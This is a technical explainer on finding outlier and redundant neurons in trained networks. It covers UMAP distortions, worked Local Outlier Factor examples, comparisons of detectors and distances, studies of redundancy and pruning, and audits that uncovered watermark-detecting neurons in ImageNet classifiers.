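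UMAP can also lose differences in density. *ScaleMAP* (2026) tested it on artificial data that included three round clusters with equal numbers of points but increasing spread. UMAP drew all three at the same size. It also drew three X shapes of equal extent at different sizes, because they contained different numbers of points. On a map of neurons, thirty near-identical band-aid neurons might therefore take up as much space as thirty loosely related dog neurons. DensMAP, a variant of UMAP designed to preserve density, restored the relative sizes of the round clusters but badly distorted the X shapes.

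The relative positions and sizes of clusters are unreliable too. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that in both t-SNE and UMAP they need not match those in the original data. If a ruler cluster is twice as far from the centre of the map as a hair cluster, the ruler neurons are not necessarily more unusual.

A map can separate even near neighbours. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports, based on visual inspection, that UMAP drastically separated some close pairs in maps of 25,000 handwritten digits and 25,000 pictures of clothing. Bergam and colleagues also cite a proof that any method with a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

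*ScaleMAP*, *Cluster and then Embed* and *EmbedOR* each propose a rival to UMAP, which creates an incentive to choose examples on which UMAP does badly. Their tests all used other kinds of data, so it is unknown how often these distortions affect maps of neurons. If the map is mainly meant to reveal single outliers, a method that tries to preserve distances may be a better choice, such as multidimensional scaling (MDS), which can work directly from D.

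### Colouring the map

A map can still be useful to show something other than distance. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) give an early example in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*. They trained a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing, and two more on handwritten digits and Japanese characters. For each network, they recorded the activations of 17,280 units on 9,984 test images and used UMAP to place the units on a plane. The number of units matches counting every position in a channel's map separately, without the pooling used elsewhere for neurons. They kept UMAP's default settings because other values did not visibly improve the maps.

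They then coloured the same map in three ways: by each unit's activation on one image, by its selectivity for a class, and by the effect of removing it. Selectivity compares the unit's average activation on its strongest class with its average on the others:

selectivity = (strongest − others) / (strongest + others)

A unit whose activation averages 6 on trousers and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The removal score has the same form, but uses changes in the network's accuracy on each class instead of activations.

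The three colourings did not match. In the clothing network, the clusters of units most selective for trousers differed from the clusters most active on a picture of trousers. When removed, almost three times as many units had their most selective effect on trousers as on pullovers. Removing a few units improved accuracy on pullovers. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to describe a unit's role.

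The colour helps check whether neurons that are close on the map are redundant. If only one of two neighbours affects accuracy when removed, they are not interchangeable. However, Meyes and colleagues removed only one unit or filter at a time, and acknowledge that they cannot tell from this whether a unit is important by itself or as part of a longer path through the network. Activations also differed greatly in size between layers, and UMAP's default distance is sensitive to size, so the layout may partly reflect these differences.

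### The Local Outlier Factor

Outlier scores replace the visual judgement with a number. The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) asks whether a neuron's surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbours. It has its own number of neighbours k, separate from UMAP's, and takes four steps:

1. For each neuron j, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, written K(j).
2. For each neuron i and each of its k neighbours j, compute the reachability distance, reach(i, j) = max(K(j), d_ij). This is the ordinary distance, except that it cannot be smaller than K(j). The minimum stops tiny distances from producing enormous densities.
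3. Compute the density around i as one divided by the average reachability distance to its neighbours:

density(i) = 1 / ( (1/k) Σ_j reach(i, j) )

4. Divide the average density around the neighbours by the density around i:

LOF(i) = ( (1/k) Σ_j density(j) ) / density(i)

A score near 1 means that a neuron's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. Higher scores mean that they are emptier.

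For the neurons at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with k = 2, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

| Position | Two nearest neighbours | K | Reachability distances | Average | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 3, 2 | 8 | 7, 8 | 7.5 | 5 |

The last neuron's density is 1/7.5, and both of its neighbours have a density of 1/1.5. Its score is therefore 7.5/1.5 = 5.

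LOF is "local" because it compares each neuron only with its own neighbours. If we add four neurons at 100, 110, 120 and 130, each is 10 away from its nearest neighbour, while the neuron at 10 is only 7 away from its own. LOF still gives all four a score of 1, because their neighbours are equally spread out. A rule based on distance to the nearest neighbour would flag them before the neuron at 10. LOF can miss a real anomaly if several neurons share it and are close together.

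LOF scores depend on k and on the form of the distance. With k = 3, the last of the original five neurons scores 3.1 instead of 5. With k = 2 and every distance replaced by its square root, it scores 2.3. Bykov and colleagues' Pearson distance takes a square root, so switching between it and one minus the correlation changes the scores, and a cut-off that works for one may not work for the other.

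### Scoring the map or the matrix

Analysts can calculate LOF from D or from the points' positions on a map. Pahde and colleagues reduce the data to a few dimensions, then look for outliers by eye or with a detector such as LOF. Bykov and colleagues apply detectors to the distances themselves and use the UMAP map for display.

The two approaches can disagree. In the five-neuron example, moving the last neuron from 10 to 1,000 raises its LOF score on the original distances from 5 to 665. UMAP's links do not change, so a score calculated on the map should not change either. If UMAP drew that neuron at 5.5, with the others still at 0 to 3, its score on the map would be 2 in both cases.

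Conversely, if the map separates a neuron from its true neighbours, as *EmbedOR* observed for some images, LOF may flag that neuron even though it is not unusual in D. UMAP also evens out the differences in density that LOF relies on. Changing min-dist spreads or tightens the points, which can change the LOF scores, so a setting chosen to make the map look good could affect which neurons an auditor examines.

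Scoring the map may have one advantage. If UMAP places a group of artefact neurons far from the rest, a person will notice the group immediately, whereas LOF on the original distances may give each member an ordinary score. It makes sense to try both and look at where they differ.

Anyone who publishes a list of outlier neurons should state whether the scores came from D or from a map. For a map, readers also need the method, its settings and the random seed. Otherwise, another researcher could repeat the search on the same network, get a different list and not know why.

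### Other detectors and a controlled test

LOF is only one of many detectors. Bykov and colleagues compared it with four others:

- An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen coordinates. Outliers tend to end up alone after fewer splits.
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary around most of the points and scores each point by its position relative to the boundary.
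- Angle-based detection measures the angles between the directions from one point to pairs of others. From a far outlier, all the other points lie in much the same direction, so the angles vary little.
- Feature bagging runs a detector such as LOF many times on random subsets of the coordinates and combines the scores.

To test the detectors, Bykov and colleagues needed a layer with known anomalous neurons. They trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of everyday things from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the ten classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. The network had 210 output neurons, and the ten for digits were the outliers to find.

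They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen digit neuron gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen object neuron. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because some detectors involve chance, Bykov and colleagues ran the detection 100 times and averaged the results:

| Distance | Angle-based | Feature bagging | Isolation forest | LOF | One-class SVM | Mean |
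|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski, p = 1 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pearson | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Natural EA, pairwise | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Natural EA, layer-wise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic EA, pairwise | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
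| Synthetic EA, layer-wise | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Three of the four EA distances did better than Pearson on average. The pairwise synthetic version reached 0.89, a strong result for a distance that uses no real images.

The choice of detector mattered as much as the choice of distance. With Pearson distance, LOF scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, while the one-class SVM scored 1.00. The Pearson distances were therefore enough to separate the digits perfectly, but an analyst who tried only LOF would have concluded that they contain almost no information about the anomaly. Averaged over the seven distances, the detectors' scores range from 0.74 for angle-based detection to 0.93 for feature bagging. The distances' mean scores vary about as widely.

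No distance scored highest with every detector. The layer-wise natural EA distance, which agreed best with human ideas of similarity, had the lowest score of the seven with the one-class SVM. Synthetic EA distances outperformed Pearson by the widest margin with LOF. For hidden layers, Bykov and colleagues went on to use LOF with the layer-wise synthetic distance, which had scored 0.87, although the pairwise synthetic distance had scored 1.00.

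Some of the variation may come from how the detectors received the data. LOF can work directly from distances, but isolation forests and feature bagging need coordinates. Bykov and colleagues say they gave the detectors only the distance matrices, but don't specify how each detector used them. If isolation forests and feature bagging took each row of D as a neuron's coordinates, they compared neurons by their distances to every neuron in the layer, which differs from the comparison LOF makes when it uses D as distances.

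For someone working through a list, an AUC of 0.90 may also be less useful than it sounds. With 200 object neurons, an average of 20 of them rank above each digit neuron. At an AUC of 0.53, the average is 94.

The test was fairly easy, since white digits on a black background look nothing like photographs of animals and furniture. It also covered only the output neurons of one network, and a band-aid neuron in a hidden layer might differ much less from its neighbours. A real audit would have no known outliers to check the detectors against, so the analyst should choose the distance and detector in advance, or report the results of several combinations.

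### How many neurons to flag

A detector ranks the neurons, but the analyst has to decide how many to count as outliers. Many programs handle this with a setting called contamination, the share of neurons to flag. At 1%, the program flags about 1% of the layer, whether or not any of those neurons are anomalous.

The contamination setting determines how many outliers Bykov and colleagues report. Using LOF with 20 neighbours and a contamination of 1%, they flagged 13 of 1,280 neurons in one network and 10 of 1,024 in another. For a layer of 512 neurons, they report five outliers but list six. These counts don't measure how many unusual neurons the networks contain, because a layer with no anomalies would have produced lists of about the same length.

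The contamination setting can also be too low. If ten of a layer's 100 neurons respond to artefacts, a setting of 1% will flag at most one of them. In the 1,024-neuron layer, Bykov and colleagues had to raise the setting to 3.5%, which lengthened the list to 35 neurons, to find one that responded to Latin text.

A cut-off on the score itself, such as an LOF of 2, allows the list of outliers to be empty. But LOF has no universal cut-off, and its values change with k and the form of the distance. Publishing the sorted scores is more informative because it shows how much the flagged neurons' scores differ from the rest. For example, a contamination of 20% would flag the last neuron whether the scores were 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 or 1.00, 1.01, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, although in the second case it hardly differs from the others.

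## Redundant neurons and the effect of over-parameterisation

An outlier search looks for large distances in D, but small distances also matter, both for the search and for an engineer who wants a smaller network.

### Clustering neurons by correlation

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, used small distances to find neurons to drop from BERT and XLNet, two language models. In these models, each layer produces 768 numbers for every word, and each of the 768 counts as a neuron. With 13 layers, BERT has 9,984 neurons. Dalvi and colleagues recorded their activations on about 44,000 words of English text and computed the distance 1 − |ρ| for every pair, where ρ is the Pearson correlation. They then grouped the neurons by agglomerative clustering with average linkage:

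1. Start with every neuron in its own group.
2. Find the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, and merge them.
3. Repeat until the smallest average distance exceeds a threshold c.

Suppose that, of three neurons, the first and second are 0.1 apart, the second and third are 0.2 apart, and the first and third are 0.5 apart. The first two merge at 0.1. The third is then at an average distance of 0.35 from the pair, so it stays out if the threshold c is 0.3 and joins if c is 0.4. If it joins, the group contains two neurons that are 0.5 apart, which is more than c.

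Dalvi and colleagues kept one random neuron from each group and trained new classifiers on these neurons, for tasks such as labelling parts of speech and judging the sentiment of a sentence. With c = 0.7, they could drop 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy, which left about 1,500 neurons in BERT and 800 in XLNet. When they also selected neurons for each task separately, fewer than 100 were enough to keep 97% of the performance on several tasks.

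A threshold of 0.7 is loose, though, because two groups can merge at an average absolute correlation of only 0.3. Two neurons with that correlation share just 9% of their variance, so many of the dropped neurons were probably not near-duplicates of the ones that stayed. With a much stricter threshold of c = 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring layers.

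The 85% also depends on training new classifiers, which can learn weights suited to the remaining neurons. The experiment shows that the neurons carry much more information than these tasks need. It doesn't show that BERT would still work without the dropped neurons, because BERT's own later layers have fixed weights that were trained with all 768 numbers as input.

### Close filters with different uses

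Achtibat and colleagues checked whether neurons with similar activations are interchangeable, using VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. Their similarity measure compares two channels, or filters, on the images that best illustrate each of them. For filter q, they took k = 40 reference images and compared the activation maps of q and p on each one:

s(q, p) = (1/k) Σ_x cos(map of q on x, map of p on x)

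The sum runs over the reference images x of filter q. Because s(q, p) and s(p, q) use different images, the final similarity is the average of the two.

This measure uses the whole activation map, so two filters are similar if they respond in the same places. Pooling each map to a single number would make the measure useless, because the cosine between two positive numbers is always 1. The measure also ignores the strength of the response, so a filter that responds at 0.1 wherever another responds at 10 gets a similarity of 1, even though the weaker filter may have almost no effect on later layers.

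Achtibat and colleagues converted the similarities to distances and drew a t-SNE map of one late layer. One cluster, around filter 281, covered facial features and fur patterns. Filter 281 was the layer's most relevant filter for a picture of a tabby cat, with 5.8% of the total relevance. Another cluster, around filter 446, covered keyboard keys, round buttons and roofing shingles. Four filters in this second cluster responded to similar parts of the pictures, but the network used them differently:

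| Filter | Reference images show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | None or weakly negative |

Filter 446 was highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four filters because of their similar activations could therefore erase differences that the network uses to tell these devices apart. However, this evidence comes from relevances, and other filters might still separate laptops from remote controls after the merge. Finding out would require removing the four filters.

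In a separate experiment, Achtibat and colleagues switched off filters in a 512-filter layer of VGG-16. For each of 250 images, they ranked the filters by relevance and set them to zero one after another. Switching off the 14 most relevant filters cut the network's confidence in its answer by 85%, and switching off 20 cut it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant filters instead, confidence stayed high until only a handful were left, and had fallen by 85% once four remained.

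The experiment shows that each prediction depends on few filters, but it is little evidence of how many the network needs for all its predictions together. We can't conclude that 500 of the 512 filters are redundant, because the ranking was different for each image, and a filter that did nothing for a tabby cat could be essential for a laptop. Removing the lowest-ranked filters first also tends to raise the confidence, because these include the filters that count against the answer.

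A neuron can also be removable without having a close neighbour. ResNet34 has shortcut connections that carry information around some of its layers. Achtibat and colleagues switched off every channel in one of these layers, which received less than 1% of the relevance, and the average confidence stayed above 80%. The channels were dispensable because the information had another route, regardless of how far apart the channels were in D.

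### Redundancy that does not show in pairs

Correlation clustering looks for neurons that resemble each other, but several neurons can jointly supply the information in another one that resembles none of them closely. Take two independent neurons a and b, each with variance 1, and a third neuron

c = (a + b) / √2

The neuron c also has variance 1, and its correlation with each of a and b is 1/√2, or about 0.71. On Dalvi and colleagues' scale, c is 0.29 away from each, so it is close to them but not a duplicate of either. Yet any two of the three neurons determine the third exactly, since c = (a + b)/√2. Any one of them can therefore be removed as redundant, but then neither of the other two is redundant.

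The correlations get smaller as c combines more neurons. If c is the sum of r independent neurons divided by √r, its correlation with each of them is 1/√r, which is 0.1 for r = 100. The other neurons still determine c completely, but every entry for c in D looks like the distance between two nearly unrelated neurons.

A whole layer could be like this, for example if its 1,000 neurons were different random mixtures of the same 100 independent signals. The correlation between two of them would typically be around 0.1 in size, positive or negative. Almost any 100 would be enough to calculate the other 900, so 90% of the layer would be redundant in this sense, but correlation clustering with c = 0.3 would merge practically none of them.

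To detect such redundancy, an analyst can predict each neuron from all the others with linear regression and record the share of its variance that the prediction explains. In the example with a, b and c, this share is 100% for each neuron, although no single neuron explains more than 50% of another's variance. The regression needs many more images than neurons. With 500 images and 512 neurons, it could fit almost any profile perfectly, even one made of random numbers.

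### Random subsets of a layer

Real networks behave somewhat like the layer of mixtures. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked neurons at random from the second-to-last layer of image classifiers and trained a new linear classifier on them. They then compared it with one trained on the whole layer. For ResNet50, a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Results barely changed from one random pick to the next. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy because the surplus is spread throughout the layer.

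They measure it as the share of neurons that can go:

DR = 1 − f / m

where m is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of random neurons that reaches a chosen fraction of the whole layer's performance, on average. Testing every subset would be impossible, so they tried five random subsets of each size. With the fraction set at 90%, the results for networks trained on ImageNet included these:

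| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

CIFAR-10 requires a similar number of neurons in all five networks. For example, it requires about 205 in VGG16 (5% of 4,096) and about 115 in ViT S-16 (30% of 384). The wider layer has more redundant neurons mainly because the task requires no more neurons than it would in a narrower layer. Tasks with more classes tend to require more neurons, and only 20% of ResNet50's neurons were redundant for classifying 102 kinds of flower.

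These five networks differ in many ways besides width, so Nanda and colleagues also retrained ResNet50 with narrower versions of the layer. Redundancy decreased as the layer shrank. When the layer had only eight neurons, the new classifier needed about 90% of them to come close to its full accuracy. Redundancy therefore depends on the layer being wide enough for the task, as over-parameterisation would suggest.

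Random subsets of more than about 20% of the neurons in ResNet50's layer did roughly as well as the same number of principal components. Principal components combine all the neurons in a way that retains as much variance as possible, so a random subset can only do this well if the information is spread widely over the layer.

Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on correlations between neurons, and others with varying amounts of dropout. Neither changed the redundancy much. This fits the idea that much of the redundancy isn't between correlated pairs of neurons, although the penalty may also have been too weak to remove many of the correlations.

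Their results raise a question about the 85% in BERT. If random neurons do nearly as well as the whole layer, good accuracy after clustering doesn't show that the clustering chose the right neurons to drop. Nanda and colleagues studied single layers of image classifiers, so random selection might do worse in BERT, but any method for finding redundant neurons should have to do better than keeping the same number at random.

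A few classes accounted for most of the accuracy lost with smaller subsets. In a medical network, average accuracy could stay almost the same while the network got much worse at recognising an uncommon diagnosis, so an engineer should check the accuracy for each class before removing neurons.

### Removing neurons singly and together

Deleting a neuron and measuring what changes is a more direct test than distance, but deleting neurons one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose two neurons both respond to irregular streaks with an activation of 4, and the network reports melanoma whenever their sum exceeds 3. Deleting either one leaves a sum of 4, so the network still reports melanoma and both neurons look unnecessary, but deleting both leaves 0 and the network misses the cancer. Conversely, deleting both of the nearly cancelling duplicates that Casper and colleagues constructed would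 change much less than deleting one.

Testing every combination of neurons is infeasible, because a layer of 512 has over 22 million groups of three. One alternative is to use the distances between neurons to choose which groups to delete.

In one version of their experiment in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the neurons of several image classifiers by their squared Spearman correlations. They deleted each cluster's neurons in one layer, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. If a cluster consists of copies, deleting it could do more damage than deleting a random group, even if each of its neurons is dispensable on its own, because it removes every copy, while deleting a random group usually leaves some copies of everything.

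More clusters were unusually important than chance would explain, but the average effect differed between networks. In VGG-16, removing clusters found layer by layer did roughly 13% more damage on average than removing random groups, while in ResNet18 it did about 3% less. Hod and colleagues also formed clusters from the network's weights, without using activations, and got broadly similar results. Engineers therefore can't assume that a whole correlated group is expendable, and it is safer to keep at least one member and test the result.

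A 2026 study of gene activity measured joint effects more closely. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, examined Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The units were not neurons but the latents of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a large set. Kendiukhov deleted eight triplets of latents, mostly with related biological functions, in every combination, and measured how much latents in a later layer changed. The result for a triplet is the ratio

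R = |d_ABC| / ( |d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C| )

where d_ABC is the effect of deleting all three and d_A, d_B and d_C are the effects of deleting each one alone. (Each d is a difference in averages divided by the spread.) A ratio of 1 means that the size of the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects. The ratio averaged 0.59 for triplets with related functions, compared with a median of 0.74 for pairs in an earlier experiment. Deleting a third latent after the first two usually added little.

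Kendiukhov concludes that the latents are highly redundant. But a ratio below 1 can come about in several ways, and backup copies aren't one of the obvious ones. The table shows what happens to an output that depends on two latents:

| How the output depends on A and B | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Either is enough for an output of 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | No finite value |
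| Both are needed for an output of 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A adds 3, B subtracts 1 | −3 | +1 | −2 | 0.5 |

In the second row, A and B are true backups for each other, and their joint effect is larger than the sum of their single effects. Kendiukhov found a larger joint effect in only 0.14% of 5,000 cases. In the third row, the ratio is low even though neither latent can replace the other. In the fourth row, the effects add up exactly, and the ratio is low only because the formula leaves out their signs.

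The third row is a real possibility because the three latents in a triplet came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an earlier one may influence a later one. If A is needed to activate B, and B is needed to activate C, deleting any one of them breaks the chain, and deleting the other two as well has no further effect. The only triplet that combined different functions had a ratio of 0.56, about as low as the ratios of the related triplets, so the low ratios may have little to do with shared biological information.

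In a separate experiment, Kendiukhov deleted 4,065 latents of layer 5 one at a time. All but eight of them had at least one clear effect on later latents. Perfect backups, which could be deleted without affecting later latents, therefore seem rare in that layer. The experiment doesn't show whether Geneformer's predictions need all these latents, because it measured only changes inside the model.

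### Scoring a neuron by its changing neighbourhood

Since each removal changes how much the remaining neurons matter, engineers often remove a few at a time and then measure again. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, combines this with a new score, which depends on how a neuron's neighbourhood changes when the layer applies its activation function, such as a ReLU:

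1. Record each neuron's profile before the activation function and after it, and standardise both.
2. Link every neuron to its nearest neighbours, once using the "before" profiles and once using the "after" profiles. The closer two linked neurons are, the larger the weight w of their link.
3. Look for ways of assigning a value x_i to each neuron i that make this ratio large:

R(x) = Σ w_before(i, j) (x_i − x_j)² / Σ w_after(i, j) (x_i − x_j)²

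4. Use the best few solutions as coordinates for the neurons, giving more weight to those with higher ratios.
5. Score each neuron by its average squared distance, in these coordinates, from its "before" neighbours.

The ratio is large when the values differ a lot between neurons linked before and little between neurons linked after. A large ratio marks places where the activation function separates former neighbours. A neuron with a low score mostly keeps its neighbours, and Wang treats it as redundant. After removing a small batch of low-scoring neurons, the procedure recomputes all the scores.

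Unlike a search for duplicates, the score doesn't check whether any other neuron could supply the same information. A neuron with a unique concept could also keep its neighbours and get a low score. If two duplicates both scored low, one batch might remove them together. Small batches make this less likely but can't rule it out.

The most direct evidence comes from LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Wang deleted small groups of neurons without retraining the network. Deleting high-scoring groups reduced accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than deleting low-scoring groups, a small but statistically clear difference. So the score contains some information about which neurons matter, at least in this network.

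The compression results are harder to interpret. Wang removed about half of the parameters from several small networks, retrained what was left and often got better accuracy than before. AlexNet, for instance, went from 68.6% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10 with 59% of its parameters removed. But the original network had trained for five passes through the data, and the pruned one trained for five more. The extra training could explain the improvement.

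Performance fell more in larger language models. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing 43.5% of the parameters cut accuracy in judging the sentiment of sentences from 91.9% to 82.3%. Removing about a quarter of BERT's parameters slightly improved its results on two of six tasks, but lowered its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical from 0.56 to 0.40. Wang doesn't compare these results with random removal or with any other way of choosing neurons. Random subsets did well in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, so it's unclear how much of the success is due to the score used to choose neurons.

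### What an outlier search needs from a layer

Pahde and colleagues assume an over-parameterised network for their outlier search, and an invented layer shows why. Suppose neurons for the same concept are 0.04 apart and neurons for different concepts are 1 apart, and we compute LOF scores with k = 2 neighbours:

| Neurons for each medical sign | Neurons for band-aids | LOF of medical neurons | LOF of band-aid neurons |
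|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, no concept has more than one neuron, and all the profiles are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Every neuron is at distance 1 from its neighbours, so all the densities are equal and every LOF score is 1. The band-aid neuron is as isolated as it is in the second row, but it doesn't stand out because every other neuron is equally isolated.

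The search depends on the case in the second row. There, the medical neurons have a density of 1/0.04 = 25 and the band-aid neuron has a density of 1, so the band-aid neuron's score is 25. In the third row, the network has three neurons for band-aids, and they lower each other's scores to 1. The layer is even more redundant than in the second row, but the search fails again.

The series of neurons at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows the same effect with unequal distances. The neuron at 10 scored 5 with k = 2. If we add two more at 11 and 12, each of the three has the other two as its nearest neighbours. The neurons at 10 and 12 now score 0.88 and the one at 11 scores 1.33, although the group is as far from the others as the single neuron was.

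Each valid concept must therefore have several redundant neurons, and the artefact must have few. If it is the other way round, the search can pick out the wrong neurons. Suppose each medical sign has one neuron, band-aids have three, and the medical neurons are at distance 1 from each other but only 0.99 from the band-aid neurons. Every medical neuron then has two band-aid neurons as its nearest neighbours. The medical neurons score about 25 because their surroundings are much emptier than those of the band-aid neurons, which score 1.

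Networks can use several neurons for one artefact. Achtibat and colleagues found at least six filters in an ImageNet classifier that responded to the watermark on a picture of a safe, and three filters for band-aids in a late layer of a skin-lesion classifier. How much such a group affects the search depends on its size and on k. With k = 3, the scores of the neurons at 10, 11 and 12 each include one neighbour from outside their group. All three score 1.81, while the other four score between 0.92 and 1.10.

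A neuron's k nearest neighbours can all come from its own group only if the group has more than k members. With the 20 neighbours that Bykov and colleagues used, a group of six watermark filters could still stand out, but a group of thirty probably could not. A larger k also makes small groups of valid neurons look unusual, so no single value suits every layer. Computing the scores for several values of k can reveal small groups that a low k hides, because their neurons stand out only at the higher values.

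Over-parameterisation doesn't guarantee close neighbours either. In the layer of 1,000 mixtures, 90% of the neurons are redundant but nearly all pairs are about equally far apart, so LOF scores would be close to 1 throughout. Nanda and colleagues' results suggest that real layers may have a lot of this kind of redundancy. Before trusting an outlier search, an analyst can compare each neuron's distance to its nearest neighbour with the typical distance in D. If few neurons have a neighbour much closer than the typical distance, the layer lacks the dense groups that the search relies on.

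Correlation clustering can help an auditor with large groups of artefact neurons, because the auditor can inspect one neuron from every group instead of only isolated neurons. Thirty band-aid neurons in one group would then need only one inspection. In a layer without close neighbours, though, almost every group has only one member, so the auditor has to inspect nearly all the neurons.

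## Telling rare neurons from spurious ones

An outlier search produces a list of neurons that are far from the others. To decide which are rare and which are spurious, an analyst has to find out what feature each one responds to and whether the network should be using that feature.

### Watermark detectors in ImageNet classifiers

Bykov and colleagues used DORA to search the last layer before the output in ResNet18. The top 1% of its 512 neurons by LOF score included neuron 154, whose synthetic images contained shapes resembling Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but some of its photographs carry them, so the researchers suspected that the neuron had learned a shortcut.

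To test the neuron, they took 998 ImageNet photographs and made a watermarked copy of each, with seven characters drawn at random from the 20 most common Chinese characters and placed at a random position. The AUC is the probability that a random watermarked image activates the neuron more than a random unmarked one. Because the characters were random, a neuron that recognised only one particular word would score poorly. Neuron 154 scored 0.94, the highest in the layer.

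Six neurons near it on the map (81, 129, 282, 347, 439 and 489) were also sensitive to the watermarks. Of a million training images, those that activated the group most included photographs with Chinese watermarks.

Bykov and colleagues then checked whether the watermarks could affect the network's output. They fed the group's synthetic images back into the network, which mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Synthetic images for the output neurons of these classes also contained character-like patterns, and earlier researchers had already linked cartons to Chinese watermarks. This is good evidence of a connection, but synthetic images can activate a neuron much more strongly than a photograph does. A more direct test would be to count how many of the 998 photographs change class when the watermark appears, which Bykov and colleagues don't report.

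Small distances revealed the same problem. The output neurons for "broom" and "safe" had a low natural EA distance, although the two objects look nothing alike. The images that strongly activated both neurons had only watermarks in common.

In MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, four of the 13 outlier neurons (397, 484, 806 and 1131) had synthetic images with Chinese-looking characters. Their neighbours on the map were also sensitive to the watermarks.

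The ten outliers in DenseNet121 included neuron 768, another detector of Chinese characters. Neuron 427, the detector of Latin text that appeared only at a contamination of 3.5%, had an AUC of 0.84 on a second probe set, which used random Latin letters.

People often fine-tune an ImageNet classifier, which means training it further on another task. Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet121 on chest X-rays and let every parameter change. Neurons 427 and 768 were still outliers afterwards, and the AUC of neuron 427 had only fallen to 0.81. The neuron could therefore still detect text, which could be a risk because X-rays often contain letters. But the probe set still consisted of ImageNet photographs, so the test doesn't show that the network's diagnoses depend on those letters.

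### Outliers that may be valid

The results were different for a CLIP model, whose training images covered a wider range of concepts than ImageNet. Bykov and colleagues flagged six of the 2,048 neurons in its last convolutional layer as outliers. The strongest outlier, neuron 1865, responded to white images and white backgrounds. The other five seemed to detect rare but natural concepts, and they found it hard to explain why these neurons were outliers.

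CLIP has no fixed set of classes, so even a neuron that responds to white backgrounds is not necessarily spurious. It would be useful for sorting product photographs by style, but it could be a shortcut for recognising the products.

Bykov and colleagues also inspected clusters on the CLIP map and found five neurons for explicit or pornographic content. None of these was among the six outliers, so an auditor who checked only the outliers would have missed them.

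The verdicts for the four networks, at the original settings, are as follows:

| Network | Flagged | Unwanted concept | Apparently natural concept | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| DenseNet121 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 7 | 5 | 23 |

(For ResNet18, the table counts the six neurons that Bykov and colleagues list, not the five they report.)

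The false-alarm rate, the share of flagged neurons that are valid, could be between 14% and 80%. It is 5 out of 35 if all 23 neurons without a verdict are spurious, and 28 out of 35 if they are all valid. Bykov and colleagues write that outliers "often" encode undesirable concepts, but this range is too wide to tell how often.

The search seems to do better than picking neurons at random. Six random neurons from a layer of 512 would include the one most sensitive to Chinese watermarks only 1.2% of the time. This calculation somewhat favours the search, because Bykov and colleagues chose the watermark test after seeing the neuron's synthetic images. With another artefact in mind, they might have tested a different neuron.

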